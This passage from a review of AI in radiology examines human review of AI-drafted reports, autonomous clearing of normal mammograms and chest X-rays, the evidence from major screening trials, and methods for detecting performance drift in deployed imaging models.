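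The best contrary evidence comes from live clinical use. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 X-ray readings that began with an AI draft. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and radiologists who evaluated the reports found no change in accuracy. An average over thousands of mostly correct drafts reveals little about the few that were wrong, but it is evidence against the idea that drafting quickly ruins report quality.

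### When errors are rare

People miss a target more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that cancers are missed more often as prevalence falls, which matters in screening, where he puts prevalence at about 0.4%. He was discussing cancers, but errors in good AI drafts are also rare, so the same effect seems likely when radiologists check them.

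Suppose a hospital group produces 50,000 AI drafts a year, 2% contain a significant error, and review catches 70% of those errors. Radiologists would then correct 700 of the 1,000 drafts with errors, and the other 300, almost six a week, would reach patients. A better model reduces this number only if the radiologists stay as alert as before.

| | Drafts with an error | Corrected in review | Reach patients |
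|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of drafts wrong, 70% caught | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 1% of drafts wrong, 70% caught | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| 1% of drafts wrong, 40% caught | 500 | 200 | 300 |

In the bottom row the model makes half as many errors and just as many patients are affected, because the radiologists have relaxed.

The 70% catch rate is also an average across types of error. If half of the 1,000 errors are invented findings, of which review catches 90%, and half are omissions, of which it catches 50%, review still catches 700 in total. But 250 of the 300 errors that reach patients are then omissions.

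A 70% detection rate may be too high an estimate for a clinic, where the radiologist is also reading the scan and has a queue waiting. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 reports with planted errors, in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior ones 80.0%. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, radiologists detected about 80%. In both studies, though, the radiologists' only task was to proofread reports for errors.

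Imperfect review of AI drafts can still leave fewer faulty reports than radiologists would produce alone. The MAIRA-X study by Sharma and colleagues found critical-error rates of 4.6% for the AI and 3.0% for radiologists. At those rates, 50,000 exams would produce 2,300 faulty AI drafts, compared with 1,500 faulty reports from radiologists working alone. If review caught 70% of the faulty drafts, 690 would remain. On these numbers, AI drafting does better as long as review catches more than about 35% of the errors. This assumes that radiologists introduce no new errors while editing. The 35% threshold may also be harder to reach if the model and the radiologist tend to overlook the same faint lesions.

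### When radiologists overrule the AI

Radiologists do not always defer to AI. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, simulated double reading on the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a radiologist or a commercial AI. Four other radiologists then reviewed the cases and could accept or remove the first reader's marks or add their own. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a radiologist.

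The difference came mainly from false alarms. Across both types of first reader, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). Among the AI's false alarms, they rejected 63% of the marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

Despite this scrutiny, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%). The AI began with many more false alarms than the radiologists, and the second readers could not remove them all. Final sensitivity was also lower (85.2% against 90.7%), although the researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. This was partly because the second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls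 this tendency, the opposite of over-relying on AI, algorithmic aversion.

The twofold difference may partly reflect the type of error. The analysis accounted for whether the first opinion was right but not for how obvious the mistake was, and a mark on a harmless calcium deposit is easy to reject. Attitude probably also mattered, because telling the second readers whether the first read came from a person or the AI raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

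These studies may conflict partly because the researchers prepared their readers differently. Sossavi and colleagues gave theirs a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures. To build trust, Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues began with five correct findings. A hospital that introduces a new tool by demonstrating its successes is closer to the approach in these last two studies.

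None of these experiments reproduces ordinary screening. With results adjusted to a realistic cancer rate, the readers in the double-reading study would have recalled 168 of every 1,000 women when the first reader was human and 208 when it was the AI. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, the recall rate was about 20 per 1,000 in both groups.

Other studies found that radiologists can resist bad AI output. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and were right 76 times, including 52 where the AI had missed a fracture. This count excludes any AI errors that most of them accepted. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, AI support changed the diagnosis in 128 of 500 brain MRI readings, improving 104 and worsening 24.

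*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking study, found that radiologists performed better on average with AI on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. According to RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published it, the AI helped readers focus more on suspicious areas. This is compatible with the result from the British readers. If the software marks most cancers correctly, its help on those can outweigh the harm on the few it misses and raise the average.

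### Heatmaps and explanations

Developers often propose heatmaps and other explanations as a safeguard, because a radiologist who sees that the AI relied on the wrong area can reject its answer. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan tested this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*, 2026). The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own decision in half of these cases, and afterwards in the other half.

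| When the radiologist saw the wrong advice | Followed it, no heatmap | Followed it, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps appear to have halved the problem, but the test was favourable to them. The radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last round, after they had already seen the same cases twice. The researchers also created the false advice by altering the AI's recommendations, not the model. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they may have contradicted the false advice and helped expose it. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may not reveal the error.

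Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested that harder case by giving clinicians predictions from systematically biased models. Accuracy fell to 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and was 63.9% when explanations accompanied them, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. This result is the better guide to practice because the errors that concern hospitals come from the model itself.

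There are also technical reasons to doubt AI explanations. Sánchez points out that most are approximations calculated after the prediction, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same image. Despite his own team's results, Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the model responded but not why. He advises radiologists to treat it only as a prompt to look again. A heatmap is little help with omissions, because it is unlikely to highlight a lesion that the model missed.

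### Reading first, confidence scores and training

An experiment by Pesapane's team gives little support for reading the scan before opening the AI's output, which he calls the easiest protection available. When the AI was wrong and showed no heatmap, radiologists who had already decided still switched to its category in 33.9% of cases, compared with 36.1% when they saw its output first. Reading first can still help with auditing if the radiologist records the first opinion, because any later change is then visible.

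As Conti and colleagues note, readers in the large Swedish trial looked at each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks. The trial compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading, so its good results don't show whether looking first works better than seeing the marks from the start. A stricter version keeps the radiologist's and the AI's opinions fully separate. In simulated double reading, Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, found that AI as an independent second reader raised sensitivity without lowering specificity. For draft reports, either approach gives up much of the time saved, because a draft is meant to spare the radiologist from starting from nothing.

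Showing the AI's confidence could help radiologists see where to look more closely. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* with 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each person judged three exams of the arm or hand, then saw a heatmap, then the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 exams. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray was abnormal. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, but neither the heatmap nor the percentage protected them from its errors.

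Many models are also confident when they are wrong, as Radiology's Last Exam showed. Pesapane adds that radiologists often mistake a score for a probability, but a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

AI can also make radiologists more confident without making them more accurate. In the study reported in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, four of five radiologists were more confident in their diagnoses with AI, and three read significantly faster. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had changed their answers after seeing the AI's. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgment.

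There is little evidence so far that training helps. Sánchez describes a randomised trial, outside radiology, of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the normal advice. The course did not prevent this harm, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced it. Clinical experience helps only partly. In the Milan experiment, the most experienced radiologists followed 30.0% of the wrong advice they saw before deciding, and the least experienced followed 41.7%.

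### Planting errors on purpose

A hospital could also slip drafts with known errors into the normal queue and count how many its radiologists catch. This would replace the assumed 70% in the example above with a measurement. If they caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably be between about 60% and 79%. A test of that size could reveal a large drop in vigilance but not a small one. Planting omissions and invented findings separately would show which type radiologists miss more often.

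Planted cases might also keep radiologists alert by making errors less rare. This follows from the research on rare targets, but none of the experiments above tested it in a working clinic. Each planted case takes up a radiologist's time, and if the radiologist signs the false report, the software must keep it out of the patient's record. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones, because a radiologist who learns to spot mix-ups of left and right may be no better at noticing a missing nodule.

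### Loss of skill

All of these safeguards depend on the radiologist being able to find the error alone. Regular use of AI may weaken that ability. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, and it was of colonoscopy, not radiology. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. They found at least one in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

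The drop appeared across 1,443 procedures and persisted after adjustment for other factors. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the type of patient or the season could explain some of the drop. The comparison also does not show that the loss lasts or that radiologists would experience it too. A similar effect in radiologists is plausible because finding polyps on a moving camera image and reading a CT scan are both visual searches.

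Sánchez proposes regularly testing how well doctors perform without AI, but notes that this idea needs testing too. A radiology department could have its radiologists read a set of old scans unaided once or twice a year, starting before it installs the software. That would work for radiologists who learned to read scans without AI, but residents who train with it from their first day have no earlier unaided results, so the department would need to compare them with residents who trained without it.

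## Autonomous reporting of exams judged normal

Current products for autonomous reporting issue reports without a radiologist only for exams that look normal. The model scores each exam for how suspicious it is. The software reports exams that score below a threshold as normal and sends the rest to radiologists. Radiologists therefore still see every false alarm, and any errors in the autonomous reports are missed findings.

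Some exams need a radiologist no matter where the threshold is set. In a Scottish screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 10.4% of mammograms met the AI's exclusion criteria, so it did not read them.

### Two products with European certificates

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the CE mark for its chest X-ray software, ChestLink, in March 2022. According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, the software reports X-rays without a radiologist when they show no abnormalities. In its review *Autonomous Radiology AI*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health prefers the term "partial autonomy", because radiologists still report everything else. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can take over 15% to 40% of a hospital's daily chest X-ray reporting. Before switching it on, the company runs the software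 on the hospital's past X-rays to see how many it could report as normal with high certainty.

At launch, Oxipit cited results from pilot sites, where ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. These are the company's own figures, and the finding of no errors depends on how thoroughly anyone checked for them. Oxipit reports that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has adopted the product, but that alone does not show that patients there receive reports no radiologist has read, since Oxipit can also supply preliminary reports and priority labels for radiologists to use.

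Vara's certificate, announced on 2 September 2026, is the first for breast screening. It covers organised screening programmes and excludes women who have symptoms. According to Vara (2026), the AI may report clearly normal mammograms on its own, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others. This requirement is looser than the double reading that many European programmes now use. The certified product includes a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading if performance signals move outside set limits.

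Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately, and national guidelines would have to allow it first. More than half of Germany's organised screening programme already uses Vara's software, but that figure covers all its uses. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* adds that Vara has not named the body that assessed the product, and that the main study behind the certificate tested AI alongside radiologists.

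### Why a high negative predictive value is weak evidence

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer. The AI reports 50,000 exams as normal, including those of 18 women who have cancer. The negative predictive value is 49,982 / 50,000, or 99.96%. Now suppose the programme instead picks 50,000 exams at random and reports them all as normal.

| | AI clears half | Lottery clears half |
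|---|---|---|
| Women cleared | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Cancers among them | 18 | 300 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.96% | 99.4% |
| Share of all cancers wrongly cleared | 3% | 50% |

The two policies differ by about half a percentage point in negative predictive value, but the lottery misses almost 17 times as many cancers.

The 3% in the bottom row doesn't account for how radiologists would have read the same exams. If two radiologists would also have missed 12 of the 18 cancers, the AI has delayed diagnosis for six women, but if they would have found all 18, it has delayed diagnosis for 18. The programme would have to weigh these delays against the false alarms that the cleared women avoid and whatever the radiologists do with the time they save.

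### How anyone learns that a cleared exam was wrong

In a real programme, nobody would know about the 18 cancers in the example, at least at first. When radiologists recall a woman, more imaging and perhaps a biopsy usually show within weeks whether she has cancer, but no further test follows when the software clears her. If the software missed a cancer, the first sign comes when she finds a lump or has her next screen two or three years later. Until then, the exam has no reference standard, and the programme's records look the same whether the software was right or wrong.

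Screening programmes have always had errors that routine checks miss, because two radiologists can both wrongly call a mammogram normal. But as long as radiologists and software read the same exams, their disagreements expose some errors within weeks. Autonomous reporting removes this comparison for the exams it clears, unless the programme has radiologists read a random sample of them.

The late evidence is also hard to interpret. An interval cancer, one diagnosed between a normal screen and the next scheduled one, may have been visible on the earlier mammogram or may have grown since. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer on 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal on the other 82. An interval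 cancer is therefore a reason to re-examine a mammogram that AI cleared, but it often doesn't prove that the AI made a mistake.

The length of follow-up also changes the apparent accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of Google's mammography AI, followed women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screen. The first radiologist's sensitivity was 43.7%, and the AI's was 54.1%. Some of the cancers that both missed had probably not been visible at the first screen. The study used a far more demanding standard than the one behind the 99% that Oxipit quotes for chest X-rays, so its percentages look much worse.

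### What the breast screening studies tested

In the four large prospective studies that dominate the discussion, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those the AI scored as normal.

| Study | Women | Who read the exams that AI scored as low risk | Cancers found per 1,000, AI strategy against standard | Recalls per 1,000, AI strategy against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Sweden) | 105,915 | One radiologist | 6.4 against 5.0 | About 20 in both groups |
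| PRAIM (Germany) | 461,818 | Two radiologists | 6.7 against 5.7 | 37.4 against 38.3 |
| ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden), AI as only first reader | 55,581 | Two radiologists, whose reads this comparison ignores | 4.4 against 4.5 | 15.5 against 29.3 |
| AITIC (Spain) | 31,301 | Two radiologists, whose reads the AI strategy ignores | 7.3 against 6.3 | 55 against 48 |

MASAI, the large Swedish trial, has the strongest design of these studies and is the only one with interval-cancer results. The researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read the exam. Readers looked at each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks. They detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading work, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

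Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), but the researchers present these counts only as descriptive results.

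Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the difference in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, because the number of interval cancers differed so little. With the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%. Some of the additional cancers may never have caused harm if left undetected, but finding them also raises sensitivity.

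These results are good for AI that works with a radiologist, but they do not apply to exams that no radiologist reads, because a radiologist could correct the AI on every mammogram. They also show how hard it would be to detect harm from autonomous reporting. MASAI had more than 50,000 women in each group and about two years of follow-up, and the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could still have been due to chance.

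Vara cites PRAIM, a study that followed 119 radiologists at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Stefan Bunk is Vara's chief technology officer. The software tagged some exams as normal. For the exams it rated most suspicious, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist if they had just judged the exam unsuspicious. Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

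The radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the normal-tagged exams, then switched to their old software for the harder ones, so the control group had more cancers to find. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and correct for this with statistical weighting. Their checks support the correction, but an observational study with this problem is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

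PRAIM contains the most direct evidence on autonomous clearing, because radiologists read the 262,055 exams (56.7% of the total) that the AI had tagged as normal. They recalled 3,067 women from this group and found 45 cancers. If nobody had read these exams, 45 women, about 1.6% of those whose cancer the programme found, would have been diagnosed later, and about 3,000 healthy women would have avoided a recall. The figure of 45 is a minimum because it excludes any cancers the radiologists also missed, and the study has not yet reported interval cancers.

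The count may also depend on how carefully the radiologists looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on an exam tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. In the AI group they found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged exams, roughly half the rate in the control group (25 among 107,164). Automation bias could explain the difference. However, the AI group recalled slightly more of its normal-tagged women (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which does not suggest that its radiologists were dismissing exams too readily. With so few cancers and no randomisation, chance or a difference between the women in the two groups is just as plausible.

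Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the normal-tagged exams. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. The safety net accounts for much of the higher detection. It led to 204 cancer diagnoses in the AI group, whereas leaving normal-tagged exams unread would have missed 20 cancers. A programme that adopted autonomous clearing without a safety net would miss the cancers in unread exams without gaining the safety net's diagnoses. The calculation also assumes double reading for the remaining exams, whereas Vara's certificate requires only one reader. Leaving normal-tagged exams unread would have removed 59% of the AI group's exams but, on the published averages, only about 46% of its reading time, because normal mammograms are quick to read.

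ScreenTrustCAD, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), comes closest to a direct comparison of AI and radiologists. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and Lunit's software read each mammogram without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged an exam, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of first readers would have found.

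Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, and AI as the only first reader found 246. All three readers together found 269, so the AI missed 23 cancers that a radiologist flagged, and the two radiologists missed 19 that the AI flagged. Using AI as the only first reader would have reduced recalls by 47%. These results may slightly understate the AI's performance, because the radiologists who made the final decision knew when only the AI had flagged an exam, which probably made them readier to dismiss the flag.

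This is strong evidence that the software finds about as many cancers as a pair of experienced radiologists. But Dembrower and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity or negative predictive value, because women whom all three readers cleared had no further tests. Because the study had a single group, it also cannot later compare interval-cancer rates between reading strategies. The hospital began using AI with one radiologist in routine screening in June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). Denmark's Capital Region has used AI since November 2021 to choose between single and double reading, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Both programmes kept a human reader for every exam.

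The Spanish trial, AITIC, tested the workflow most like Vara's new mode. Elías-Cabot and her colleagues in Córdoba applied two strategies to the same women between March 2022 and January 2024. One was standard double reading. In the other, exams that the AI classed as low risk counted as normal, and radiologists double-read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection by 15.2%, but it also raised recalls by 14.8%, and so failed the trial's test for recall. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it passed, which contradicts the trial's own abstract.)

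The extra recalls came from exams that radiologists read with AI support, since women cleared by the software cannot be recalled. They occurred in ordinary mammography, while recall and detection both stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays of the breast from several angles. As in PRAIM, the total number of cancers found can rise even if some are missed among the cleared exams.

### Normal chest X-rays

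A chest X-ray can show dozens of abnormalities, so "normal" is a broader claim than "no sign of breast cancer". *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal X-rays from the rest. Three of them show how much sensitivity and negative predictive value can differ. The reviewers reconstructed the counts for the second and third studies from published accuracy figures.

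| Study | X-rays with an abnormality | Cleared by AI | Abnormal among those cleared | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (ChestLink) | 72% | 130 | 10 | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 936,252 | 749 | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| Indian health system | 0.3% | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 66.7% | 99.9% |

Although ChestLink has the highest sensitivity of the three, it has the lowest negative predictive value because most of the Danish patients had abnormalities.

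The Danish study used X-rays of 1,529 patients from emergency departments, outpatient clinics and wards at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal X-rays but only 8.5% of all X-rays, well below the 15% to 40% that Oxipit advertises. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would clear about 25% of all X-rays in a hospital where 10% are abnormal. The product therefore saves the most work where few X-rays are abnormal.

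The most favourable study in the review, led by the review's first author, covers 575,549 X-rays in Moscow. The software reportedly cleared 54.8% of them, missed 290 abnormal ones and raised no false alarms among 315,201 normal ones. The absence of false alarms is hard to believe and suggests that the reference standard was not independent of the software. The study also classed 45% of X-rays from the general population as abnormal, although the usual figure, according to the review, is 1% to 20%.

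Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. Their own assessment supports more caution, because only two of the 11 studies were prospective and the reviewers rated five, including the Danish one, at high risk of bias. A larger British evaluation of ChestLink, previewed in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, compared it with 82,761 clinical reports. If both the software and the original radiologist missed a tumour, that comparison would count the x-ray as correctly cleared.

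### Whether a radiologist should read every chest X-ray

Warren Gefter and Saurabh Jha, chest radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania, debated autonomous reporting at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2025. Jha argued that a hospital chest X-ray is now mostly "a data point", like a white blood cell count, which a laboratory machine reports without a pathologist confirming the number. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes Jha's proposal for X-rays taken with portable machines. The AI would report where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax. Radiologists would do quality control. Jha asked why anyone would use AI if a radiologist had to check every X-ray.

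Gefter called totally autonomous reading "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", according to Klenske. He argued that the models cannot reason about complex cases, and gave examples of absurd errors, such as a chest X-ray report that mentioned a hip replacement. He said that autonomous AI would need constant, reliable checks for declining performance, and that no such checks existed yet. He preferred to have AI draft reports for radiologists to review.

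They disagree less about normal exams than these positions suggest. Gefter accepts that AI does well at identifying X-rays that are normal or need no action, and at tuberculosis screening in places with many cases and few doctors. Software that writes free text invented the hip replacement he cites, which a product that can only issue a standard normal report could not do. The objection from Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist who judged the debate, doesn't apply to such a product either. According to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, she found unsupported statements in 5% to 55% of reports from four generative models. In an informal poll of readers, 68.4% sided with Gefter.

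Jha's comparison with a blood count works for a tube position, where the doctor has asked a specific question, but less well for findings that nobody was looking for. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes using AI to recheck 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, 25 of them lung nodules. Jha's three-part summary has no place for a nodule. That omission may be acceptable for an intensive care patient X-rayed every morning, but not for a smoker whose family doctor has sent him for his first X-ray in years.

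The same study supports Jha in another way. Radiologists had missed all 35 findings, and an autonomous system that misses a nodule does additional harm only if the radiologist would have seen it. The true number of missed findings was probably higher, since the researchers followed up only X-rays on which the AI disagreed with the report.

Requiring a human to read every exam also causes delay. Suppose a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and its radiologists can read 180. The backlog grows by 20 a day, and after 45 working days a new X-ray waits a working week. Patients with unsuspected tumours wait in that queue behind people with normal lungs. Software that cleared 10% of the X-rays would stop the backlog growing. At the 8.5% that ChestLink cleared in Denmark, it would still grow, but by only three a day.

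A hospital could instead use the AI's score to move exams that are probably normal to the back of the queue and still have a radiologist read them. A patient whose abnormality the AI missed would then wait days or weeks for a correction instead of months or years. This approach works only if the radiologists eventually catch up, because reordering the queue does not reduce the number of X-rays they have to read. Where no radiologist is available, as in some of the tuberculosis programmes that Gefter has in mind, the realistic alternative to an AI report may be no report.

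## Monitoring a deployed model when the truth arrives late

A model can do well in every test before installation and begin to fail a year later because the scanners, the software or the patients have changed. A hospital can see the model's inputs and outputs the same day, but it may take months or years to learn which patients had cancer. Monitoring therefore relies mostly on faster signals that measure accuracy only indirectly.

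### What changes after installation

Distribution shift often begins with a new machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from Siemens, GE and Philips machines. The median score, out of 100, was 10 for Siemens, 8 for GE and 3 for Philips. The gap remained after adjustment for age, breast density and family history. With a threshold of 23 for all machines, the software flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens and GE images but only 65.7% (23 of 35) on Philips images. An executive at iCAD, the manufacturer, said most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

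A site that switched from the Siemens machine to the Philips machine and kept the same threshold would probably miss more cancers from the first day. Its staff might welcome the change, because the share of women flagged would drop from about 23.5% to 5%.

Shift can also produce too many flags. The British study of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, included a silent trial at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24. The researchers had set the thresholds using images about eight years older. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so it still ranked the women well, but its thresholds were wrong. A newer model of mammography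 machine was probably one cause. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on that machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older model.

Other changes are easier to overlook because no new equipment arrives. A scanner's manufacturer may update its image processing. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated an update that sharpened mammograms, and the AI's balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly. The AI's supplier may also release a new version. The patient population changes too. European screening programmes are extending their age ranges, as Vara points out, which can change the prevalence of cancer. Occasionally a new disease appears, as COVID-19 did in 2020.

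### What a hospital can watch

Four kinds of signal are available, and the faster ones are generally further from the truth about the patient.

| Signal | What it can detect | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics, such as image features, scanner settings and patients' ages | A new scanner, protocol or mix of patients | Days to months, depending on the number of scans | Whether accuracy has changed, and faults in the AI software |
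| Distribution of the model's scores | A threshold that no longer fits | Days to weeks | Gains and losses that cancel out in the total |
| Disagreement with radiologists | Errors that radiologists correct | Hours to days | Errors that radiologists share or accept |
| Confirmed outcomes | A real change in sensitivity | Months to years | Small changes, and failures in small groups of patients |

### Changed images with unchanged accuracy

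To monitor inputs, a hospital keeps a reference set of scans from a period when the model worked well and compares recent scans with it. A neural network first reduces each image to a list of numbers. One common measure of the difference between the two sets is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

In this formula, x and x′ are two scans from the reference set, y and y′ are two recent scans, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how similar two scans are, for example from near 0 for very different scans to 1 for identical ones. If nothing has changed, a recent scan resembles a reference scan as much as another recent scan, and the MMD is close to zero. If the recent scans differ from the reference scans, the last average falls and the MMD rises. To check whether a rise could be due to chance, the software repeatedly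 shuffles the scans between the two sets and recalculates the MMD.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital group in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. Their most sensitive method, which combined image features with the model's outputs, detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed during that time. The images had changed, but anyone who took the alarm as a sign of lost accuracy would probably have been wrong.

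The AUC was averaged over 14 findings, so it could stay stable even if performance on one of them fell. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but the results for individual findings were more sensitive. The answers used to score the model came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and that software can also become less accurate when patients or reporting styles change.

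How quickly such a test reacts depends on the number of scans and on which patients change. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined method detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it never did. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays. The method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain this difference.

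Research outside radiology also suggests that changes in a model's inputs are an unreliable sign of lost accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour-detection model on 20 batches of tissue slides from unfamiliar sites. A large change in the slides' appearance did not necessarily make the model less accurate. Accuracy suffered when changes moved slides close to the model's boundary between tumour and normal tissue, and a measure of appearance alone cannot distinguish these changes from harmless ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the correlation between input drift and lost performance as weak. An input alarm is a good reason to check accuracy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate statistical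 tests for changed data and changed performance.

### Unchanged images with different results

A new version of a model can also give different results on the same images. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the mammography product Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams. The newer version was better overall, giving the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one.

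But 11 of those cancers lost their top score in the update. Among the 200 interval cancers, 24 lost it and 23 gained it, so the number with a top score only fell from 90 to 89. An input monitor would not have detected these changes. Counting top scores would not have helped much either, because their share of all exams rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, or about six more exams a month at a site that screens 1,000 women monthly.

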